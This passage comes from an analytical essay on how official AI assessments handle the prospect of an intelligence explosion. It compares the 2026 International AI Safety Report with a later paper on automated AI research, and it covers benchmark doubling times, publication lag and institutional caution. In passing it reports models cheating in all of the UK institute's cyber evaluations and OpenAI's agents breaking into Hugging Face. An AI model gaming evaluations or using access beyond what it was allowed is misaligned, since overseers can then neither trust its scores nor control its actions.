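| Evidence on the feedback loop | Minimal | Preliminary, sometimes mixed and partly indirect |
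| Possible size of the effect | Decades of progress in years | Years of progress in months or less |
| Probability of an intelligence explosion | None | None |
| Advice to governments | Plan for several scenarios | Require companies to report on automation, prepare ways to constrain it, and prepare society |

The two texts are more alike than their reputations suggest. Both say that the evidence is thin and describe a similar compression of progress. Neither claims that an explosion is coming, and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the September authors consider one far from certain. They also decline to give odds, so the panel of nominees can't be the whole reason the February report gives none. A note in the September paper suggests another reason, that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure one.

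The two accounts differ most in the order of their arguments. Bengio and colleagues discuss automated research in a section on what might slow AI down, and stop at the point where experts disagree. Chan and colleagues begin with the loop and ask whether each obstacle would stop it. A shortage of training data, for example, could hold back biology more than AI research, where an AI agent can quickly test whether a change worked. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion, and that AI's productivity gains have not reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it.

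Uncertainty also supports different conclusions in the two texts. In the official report it is a reason for policymakers to prepare for several futures and avoid overreacting, while in the paper it is a reason to act before the facts are in, because an intelligence explosion could outrun normal policymaking. Both are defensible responses to weak evidence, but the official report's rules forbid recommending specific policies, and the paper was under no such restriction.

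### What else changed between the two

The seven months between the two documents explain only part of the difference. Much of the September paper's evidence that AI already does a large share of research comes from 2026, including Anthropic's figures on its own work, METR's January update of its time horizons and a July study of how close the gains are to the threshold. Bengio and colleagues could not have used any of it. This newer evidence largely explains why the September paper takes full automation within a few years seriously. It explains much less about why the official chapter lacks the 2025 estimates behind the paper's most dramatic numbers.

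Hinton attributes the change to the passage of time. He wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

The documents Bengio put his name to before February 2026 help to separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of format. In March 2024 he signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which held that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. So he was worried about self-improvement almost two years before the official report appeared. In May 2024 he, Hinton, Mindermann and others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They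 urged governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and noted that AI was already helping speed up its own development. But they did not build their case around an intelligence explosion.

The 2024 *Science* article resembles the September paper in almost everything except its date. The people who signed it had also chosen to do so and wanted governments to act. If the format alone produced the alarm about an explosion, the *Science* article should have contained just as much. It contained much less, which suggests that new evidence did change Bengio's and Hinton's views.

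In February, Bengio signed a foreword to the official report saying that AI may be "the most significant technological transformation of our time" and that its pace raised daunting challenges, but that working with the other experts had left him hopeful. He didn't mention AI that improves itself. In September, he and his co-authors wrote that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in human history. Forewords are ceremonial, so the omission in February is only weak evidence that he did not yet give the scenario that much weight.

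Self-selection is harder to allow for. Only four of the 34 people on the official writing team signed the September paper. Some of the others may never have been asked, but some clearly see things differently. Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued together that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, did not take part either (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). A paper by people who agree to sign it will be firmer than a report by people chosen to cover a range of views. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the signatories wrote in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's signature does not commit OpenAI.

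A varied group can still write something definite. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) came out of a two-day meeting of twenty people from universities, industry, civil society and government. They reached general agreement on how autonomous AI research could become dangerous, on two thresholds and on four policy recommendations. Their question was easier than the one about takeoff, though, because people can agree on what to do about a danger while disagreeing about when it will arrive, and the dispute over takeoff is mostly about timing and speed.

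The wish to prompt action also affects what a report says. The online summary of Chan and colleagues' paper tells heads of government that they urgently need to prepare. It says the feedback loop could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, but leaves out computing power, the obstacle on which the paper found mixed evidence. Bengio and colleagues' summaries err in the other direction, for example by giving the lower of two figures for the growth in computing power. An official who reads only the summaries will therefore think the two documents differ more than their full texts do.

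Drafting for agreement probably had a limited effect. It is a good explanation for the loop's place under "bottlenecks" and for the vague "some have hypothesised", and it may explain the missing estimates. It does not explain the missing odds, because the freer text lacks them too. New evidence better explains the greater urgency in September.

### Least drama, and the glaciers

Climate science has a longer record of errors by careful assessors. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underpredicted at least some important features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC volumes on physical science. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it mainly to scientists' habit of valuing restraint and moderation and their wish not to look alarmist.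 Government delegates played a smaller part in their explanation.

Sea level is the best-known case. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because models could not yet represent them well enough. The IPCC said so, added that it could not rule out larger values, and declined to give an upper bound. But people quoted the range, not the caveats. Its top end was also lower than the 0.88 metres in the previous assessment, so readers comparing the two could conclude that the danger had shrunk. When the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow in 2013, its range for the late century became 0.26 to 0.82 metres.

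The AI report has a similar asymmetry. Its dated projection, that AI will handle tasks lasting several days by 2030, assumes a steady trend and so excludes the feedback loop that might break it. The report describes that loop in nearby text, just as the ice was disclosed, but a reader who remembers only the number will expect the slower future.

An IPCC report has also erred badly in the other direction. The 2007 volume on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciologists regarded this as physically impossible, given how much ice there is. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the IPCC didn't withdraw it until January 2010. Bommasani recounts that an outside body reviewed the whole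 process later that year, at the request of the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair. The 2035 claim appeared deep in a chapter, not in the summary that governments approve line by line. That approval may make the summary less candid, but it gives hundreds of people a reason to check every sentence.

The AI report has less of that protection. According to Bommasani, its sources don't have to be peer reviewed, and the writers use their own judgement of each source's originality, impact and transparency. Requiring peer review would be impractical, because much of the important evidence in the field comes from companies and online research notes. But without that requirement, an AI version of the glacier mistake could occur, in which a weak claim enters the text because it has been repeated often enough. Some caution about the 2025 estimates of r was therefore reasonable.

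The climate parallel holds for the habits of scientists, which Brysse and colleagues mostly blamed for underprediction. It is weaker in other respects. Many climate projections could be checked against thermometers and satellites within a decade, whereas an intelligence explosion has never happened and may never happen. Climate assessors who left out rapid ice flow knew that glaciers could speed up because they had seen it happen. Brysse and colleagues also chose their cases to test a suspicion of underprediction, so their findings show that cautious assessors can underpredict, but not how often they do. The climate record is therefore a reason to look closely at whatever an AI assessment leaves out of its numbers, but it does not establish that the omitted process will be large.

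## How publication delay makes reports run behind

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, two months after its evidence cut-off. That is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors, and the gap would hardly matter on a slow-moving subject. But many official numbers on AI describe quantities that double every few months, so even a short delay makes those numbers too low in every edition, however careful the writers are.

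### What a delay costs

If a time horizon grows exponentially, its length some months after the last measurement is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

Here h0 is the horizon at that measurement, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time in months. Anyone who takes the printed figure h0 as current underestimates the horizon by a factor of 2^(t/T). That factor depends only on the age of the evidence and the doubling time, so it stays the same in every edition, however long the horizon gets. With evidence two months old and a doubling time of seven months, it is 1.2. The error is then about seven minutes on a half-hour horizon and almost nine hours on a 40-hour horizon. If the horizon instead grew by a fixed five minutes a month, the same delay would always produce a ten-minute error, which would soon be trivial relative to the horizon.

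Few people read a report on the day it appears. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, a September 2026 story in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, repeated the February figures, including the 700 million weekly users of AI, when the evidence was at least nine months old. The table gives the factor by which a printed horizon is too low at different ages, for the shortest and longest doubling times in the UN panel's range.

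| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (publication day) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 9 months (the Kenyan story) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 14 months (eve of the next annual edition) | 4 | 11 |

Over longer periods, a wrong doubling time causes more error than old evidence. After two years, projections from these two rates differ about sixfold, even with current data.

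### From half an hour to three hours

Bengio and colleagues projected that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027, based on a half-hour 80% horizon and a seven-month doubling time. METR updates these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The longest 80% horizon listed there was 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

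That is 186 minutes, or 6.2 times the official figure. The horizon had therefore doubled about 2.6 times, which should have taken 18 months at the official rate. Counting from the evidence cut-off, AI should have reached 186 minutes in June 2027, but it did so 13 months earlier.

Dating the official figure to the cut-off makes the measurement behind it look slightly more recent than it was. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues give 25 minutes, METR's August 2025 result for OpenAI's GPT-5. Starting from that result, the trend reaches three hours in April 2027, still 11 months late.

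Some of the jump comes from a change in METR's test tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. On the new set, the estimated 50% horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5, from 138 minutes to 214, and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose in proportion to its 50% horizon, the official figure of 30 minutes would be about 46 on the new set. The jump to 186 minutes would then be two doublings instead of 2.6, so the change of tasks could account for up to a quarter of it. The remaining two doublings took five to nine months, depending on the starting point.

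The measurements are also noisy. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 on the new tasks runs from 117 to 480 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and it now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The seven-month trend includes the easy stretch, so there was good reason to expect growth to slow once horizons passed half an hour. Growth sped up instead, which makes the jump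 look more impressive.

METR's tracker runs late too. One evaluation takes at least a week or two, METR has limited staff, and in August the tracker had no entry newer than May's. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. The next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November. It added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. So the May reading doesn't look like a one-off.

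### Mathematics and hacking

Experts forecast that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems on the FrontierMath test by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and this forecast fell behind even faster. According to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), the UN panel reported in July 2026 that the score had risen from 19% to 88% in a single year. AI appears to have passed the level forecast for 2030 about four years early.

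The two figures may not cover the same problems. FrontierMath ranges from olympiad-style to research-level questions, and the forecast was about an easier part of it. If the 88% covers the whole test, AI probably did better still on the easier part. The problems also changed. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the 88% refers to the corrected set, and every faulty problem had previously caused a right answer to be marked wrong, the same system would have scored about 51% on the old set (0.88 × 0.58). Even under that extreme assumption, AI had nearly reached the 2027 forecast by the middle of 2026.

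Publication delay does little to explain this miss, because the recent scores were public. The best systems had gone from about 10% at the start of 2025 to about 25% in October. A straight line through those two points reaches 55% in April 2027 and 75% in April 2028, so the experts' median forecast for 2030 implied slower progress than that trend. Bengio and colleagues published the forecast and the 25% score in the same chapter.

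By February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had cut its first estimate of the doubling time on cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, and in May it reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year and the second 5.9-fold, so a ministry that planned around the first would have expected less than half the growth implied by the second. But the institute published its revisions within months, about as fast as a public body can be expected to work.

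Testers normally cap the computing power an AI agent may use on a task. AISI later found that raising the cap changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve, which complicates the trend. Low caps may therefore have hidden some ability all along, and raising them could look like faster progress. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which inflates scores if testers miss it.

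### Evidence that stays inside companies

The formula counts from the last public measurement. AI research automation may not have one, because most of the data stays inside the companies and official assessments rely mainly on published studies.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of those records. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

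October 2025 is before the cut-off for the February report. So when Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on the feedback loop as minimal, the speed-up may already have begun at Anthropic, which had reviewed their draft. Anthropic could not have been sure of it either, since it takes months of later scores to show that a trend has changed, but it was better placed than any official to see a change coming.

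Even in 2026, outsiders would have struggled to spot the acceleration. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The general acceleration appears only when unreleased models are included. He notes that METR's team, which tracks these trends professionally, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

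Publication only partly solved the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is hard to dismiss if one is worried about takeoff. Because of the redactions, though, an official report can cite METR's conclusion but can't weigh the redacted evidence behind it.

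Companies' own publications can understate too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version of its report was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate but left readers with too low a number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic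 risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An official who had quoted Anthropic word for word in August would have repeated the understatement.

### Notes and updates

The International AI Safety Report acknowledged the delay in its first edition. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did much better on hard tests of science and programming. In a Chair's note added to the edition the UK government published in January 2025, Yoshua Bengio wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that readers should take the risk assessments knowing AI had gained abilities since they were written. The note warned readers promptly and openly, but they had to work out for themselves how much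 to adjust each chapter.

The second edition has no such note, though one would have helped. On 19 December 2025, after the cut-off, METR published a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, almost twice the two and a half hours in Bengio and colleagues' supplement. METR's figure was public well before February.

The other remedy was to publish more often. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* appeared in October 2025, nine months after the full report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up. In those nine months, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had gone from a novelty of uncertain importance to an everyday tool.

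An update halfway through the year, with the same two-month lag, cuts the age of the oldest evidence a reader relies on from 14 months to eight. The worst error falls from fourfold to about 2.2-fold if horizons double every seven months, and from 11-fold to fourfold if they double every four.

But the article also reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Tripling in seven months means doubling every 4.4 months or less. Four months after publishing the article, the same three people led a report that projected to 2030 from a slower doubling time of seven months.

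### Do the errors all run one way?

A series of low figures could result from either publication delay or bias, so bias has to be judged by the error left after allowing for the delay. The official trend predicts an 80% horizon of 50 minutes for May 2026. Allowing for the largest plausible effect of the new tasks raises that to 78 minutes, but the chart showed 186. The remaining factor of 2.4 comes from noise and from the choice of a seven-month doubling time.

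That choice was cautious but not unreasonable. METR's full series since 2019 gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months. The faster rate, 109 days, comes from a shorter stretch of the same data, covering models since 2024 on the old tasks, and one or two strong releases can easily distort a short stretch. The 80% horizon, which Bengio and colleagues chose to project, had also been growing slowly. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes when the previous best was 20, and a forum user posting as tdko took this as strong evidence against the runaway growth in *AI 2027*. In mid-2025, progress had slowed on that measure but sped up on the 50% measure. Seven months was a reasonable compromise that turned out badly. Bengio and colleagues can fairly be blamed for giving the projection without a faster alternative, since their own October article supplied one.

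Findings can also go out of date as AI tools and the way people use them change. To show that AI's practical benefits are uncertain, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, although the programmers believed they were working faster. METR, which ran the experiment, was changing its method by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure of productivity. The 19% figure may have been right for the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to the effect of 2026 tools.

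The strongest evidence that assessments instead overstate progress comes from comparing benchmark time horizons with real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. Naam writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's November update is partly consistent with this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check a choice of research direction.

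Bengio and colleagues' warning about tidy benchmark tasks has held up better than their estimate of the doubling time. Their projection for the benchmark was too low, but a minister who took "tasks lasting several hours" to mean several hours of an engineer's ordinary work could still have expected too much.

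## Institutional caution and political pressure

Public bodies have reasons, some of them good, to leave a fast takeoff out of an assessment or mention it too briefly for anyone to act on it. These reasons can make an assessment too low even if one person writes it quickly from the newest evidence.

### Why an agency keeps quiet

Officials have to defend what they publish to ministers and newspapers, and a warning about something that has never happened gives them little to point to. They also pay unevenly for their mistakes. Suppose an agency thinks a fast takeoff has probability p. If it warns the public and nothing happens, it suffers a cost F in ridicule and lost trust. If it stays quiet and the takeoff comes, it suffers a cost M in blame. Warning is the better bet for the agency only if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which works out as

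p > F / (F + M)

An agency may suffer little from missing a takeoff, because nearly everyone else will have missed it too. If a false alarm is three times as bad for the agency as a miss, its own interests favor warning only when it puts the chance of takeoff above 75%. If a miss is nine times as bad for the public as a false alarm, the public would want a warning at 10%. An agency that put the chance at 30% would then stay quiet even though the public would want a warning. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap exists whenever an agency minds a false alarm more, relative to a miss, than the public does.

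In the model, the agency must either warn or say nothing. In practice, an agency could also publish the 30% estimate and let readers weigh the consequences themselves. That number would presumably be useful to the national security practitioners who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept.

Silence became riskier for any agency that works on AI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That may be part of why British officials have since been blunter about acceleration than the February report was.

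Governments that pay for assessments also influence them, because they choose the questions and usually want growth or military advantage from AI. An agency that can't inspect a company's records has to either repeat the company's claim or leave it out, and leaving it out is easier to defend.

### Decades away: Washington in 2016 and 2017

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, described an intelligence explosion in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines "quickly race far ahead of humans in intelligence". In a footnote, the council called such explosive growth far from certain and perhaps impossible. It also thought a slow takeoff was plausible, with machine intelligence continuing to rise gradually after passing the human level.

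The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones. This is a good argument if general AI is decades away, but it fails if general AI is a few years away, because some policies, such as a rule constraining automated AI research, make sense only if the fears are justified. The council's argument therefore depended on a forecast of when general AI would arrive.

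The council agreed with what it called a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, two senior White House officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). Yet the council also cited a survey of AI researchers, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents gave general AI at least an even chance by 2040. The two views are hard to reconcile unless nearly all of that chance falls in the last four years. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and elsewhere it put expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away, a range too wide to support the letter's "very unlikely".

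JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, was harsher. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), written for the Pentagon, it said that to most computer scientists the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in artificial general intelligence (AGI), and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI.

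The Pentagon had asked JASON four questions, all about the present. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would need, and JASON's answer, "Generally speaking, no", was reasonable. The Pentagon had not asked when general AI might arrive or what would happen in the years afterward. According to *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat*, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists described such reports as purely advisory, though often influential, and said that JASON writes them only because the Pentagon asks and pays.

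The choice of witnesses mattered too. Of the 17 people who briefed the group, nine came from universities, seven from government and one, Peter Norvig of Google, from a company. Nobody came from OpenAI, which had started six months earlier with general AI as its stated aim. JASON itself found that cutting-edge research was increasingly possible only for large organisations with huge datasets and banks of chips. The group did hear about the prospects for general intelligence from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had publicly warned about the risks of advanced AI.

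JASON could also err in the other direction. It wrote in its summary that policy now held back self-driving vehicles more than technology did, but fifty pages later it said that the vehicles' performance was only just becoming acceptable in benign conditions.

### Whether officials lagged the companies

In 2016, officials' views on timing seem to have matched those of most people in the field, in companies as well as universities. The evidence is mostly the council's own description of what private-sector experts thought, which also mentioned some influential industry leaders with darker views. Elon Musk, for one, had called AI "our biggest existential threat". The industry itself was divided, and officials sided with the larger group.

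Even critics who worried about superintelligence were fairly pleased with the council's report at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on the problem for years, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term risks.

Insiders also had less private knowledge at the time. The council noted that most basic AI research took place in universities and in commercial labs that regularly published their findings. An official who read the papers could see much of what a company's scientist could see. The council warned that competition might make the labs more secretive and their progress harder to monitor, and it asked industry to keep the government updated, including on whether any milestone was likely soon. It was right about the secrecy,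 and ten years later Chan and colleagues were still asking for companies to report on their automation of research.

The first accusation, that official documents lag behind insiders, therefore has little support from 2016 and 2017. Officials then shared the views of most of the people they asked, whether or not those views were right. Consulting people in the same way would produce a real lag in 2026, because the best-informed people now work where outsiders can't read their results.

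The 2016 report also shows how economic aims shape official assessments. The White House economists quoted in it weren't worried about AI moving too fast. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said that innovation in fields such as AI would have to speed up a lot to move productivity growth, and that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". The report's summary of economic effects covers the automation of particular tasks, lower-wage jobs and retraining. In this outlook AI's effects arrive gradually, and the report mentions the intelligence explosion only in a separate passage on general AI, as a long-term concern. An economist who expects gradual effects has no reason to ask what a takeoff would do to output or employment.

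### Two new names and a missing signature

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as support for innovation and the centre as companies' main point of contact in government.

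Critics who suspect political pressure can fairly point to both name changes. A body with "innovation" in its name will find it awkward to announce that AI development is about to run out of control. The British change is weak evidence of such pressure, though. Ten months after it, the institute published its results on simplified AI research tasks, and its directors later wrote to the prime minister about acceleration. If the new name was meant to keep takeoff off the agenda, it failed. The word "security" may even have helped, since ministers expect bad news on that subject.

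The American refusal to back the second *International AI Safety Report* looks more directly political. The Commerce Department had appeared in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts of the second edition and then declined to sign the final version. Britain, China and the European Union backed it. The department did not answer a journalist's request to explain the decision.

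The reason remains unknown. Washington may have disliked the content, or it may have been leaving international arrangements in general, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. If it did object to the content, takeoff would be an odd reason, since Bengio and colleagues had only called acceleration plausible and had declined to say how likely it was.

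The feedback is more troubling than the missing signature. If American officials persuaded the writers to soften a passage and then declined to sign, the change weakened the report without winning their support. If the writers rejected the comments, that is evidence that they resisted pressure. The comments are not public, so either could be true. Bengio said only that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

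By September 2026 the White House had a clearer position on policy than on takeoff. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating international structures that could constrain innovation (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*). He also pointed to American work on testing models. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on controls and audits.

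None of this shows how fast the administration thinks AI will advance. Officials might oppose AI rules because they expect slow progress and see no need for them, or because they expect a fast takeoff and want America to get there first. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). American intelligence analysts already follow rules that tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and the force could use the same rules if it writes an assessment.

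### A bigger word for the same machines

The force's name means less than it seems to. On 29 September Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in laws and existing documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. For now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, for goals set by people.

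Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the older term "superintelligence," used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, according to Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* People who forecast a takeoff use the word for the far end of that process, but the order applies it to everything from the beginning.

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's reason for the change: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial". The order adds that today's systems "far exceed" what the founders of the field imagined, which is true of some of them, but it contains no forecast, test result or date. Public opinion may have mattered more. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve it, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would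 oppose a new data centre in their community.

Experts have mostly treated the change as exaggeration. Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, said that the term overstates what AI can currently do, and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing", according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. They are right about the word, but the order doesn't show that official Washington overstates takeoff, because it makes no claim about takeoff. A federal report on the risks of "super intelligence" might now be about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The number of times federal documents mention the word will jump sharply after September 2026, but the jump will reflect no change in what officials expect.

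The confusion has spread to the companies. On earnings calls about a month after the order, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk said "super intelligence" where they would once have said "AI", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept the old term, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Alexandr Wang, who works for Zuckerberg, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving. He probably meant the older sense, since he went on to describe systems a thousand times more capable than people, but the word alone would not have made that clear.

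Company filings may also have to use the term "super intelligence". In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, would soon require it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would take a long time to adopt and might violate the right to free speech.

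One part of the order could still produce something like an assessment. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities the order describes, and to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the law. If Congress limited the definition to systems well beyond human ability, some federal body would have to decide which systems qualified, and so take a position on the question that the new name currently leaves open.

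### The case for caution

The best argument for official caution is that past AI forecasts have been unreliable. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. A government that believed each of them would have spent half a century on alert, and its ministers might well have begun ignoring warnings before one proved right.

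The council also cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That is a stronger reason for a public body to say little about 2050 than about the next two or three years, when many insiders now expect a takeoff to begin.

Investors and foreign governments are also more likely to act on an official statement than on a blogger's, so a ministry that announces an imminent takeoff may persuade a rival to race towards it. If the ministry never checked the figures behind its claim, it has lent its authority to a company's sales pitch. On this view, an agency should publish what it can verify and leave the rest to people whose mistakes do less harm.

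I find this persuasive as an argument against publishing a fast takeoff as the official forecast, but it doesn't support the long timelines that cautious bodies have tended to publish instead. "At least decades" was as impossible to check in 2016 as "within five years" would have been. JASON wasn't being cautious when it used the word "uninformed", because it was dismissing a possibility that its evidence couldn't rule out. Caution should widen a forecast's range of dates in both directions. Bengio and colleagues came closer to that than either American body did, because they refused to rank their paths.

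Agencies can also report predictions without endorsing them. The council suggested surveying experts repeatedly to see how their judgments change, and running forecasting tournaments in which participants have money at stake. Nobody can verify in advance that general AI will arrive in 2030, but an agency can verify, for example, that a third of the researchers it surveyed expect it to, up from a tenth a year earlier. It can also ask company staff the same question under the same conditions and publish their answers alongside everyone else's.

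## Did the safety community capture the assessors?

Official caution tends to lower estimates of takeoff, but other critics think the safety community has raised them. They say that people who feared superintelligence long before there was much to measure took jobs, advisory posts and grants close to government, and that officials then wrote those fears into public documents.

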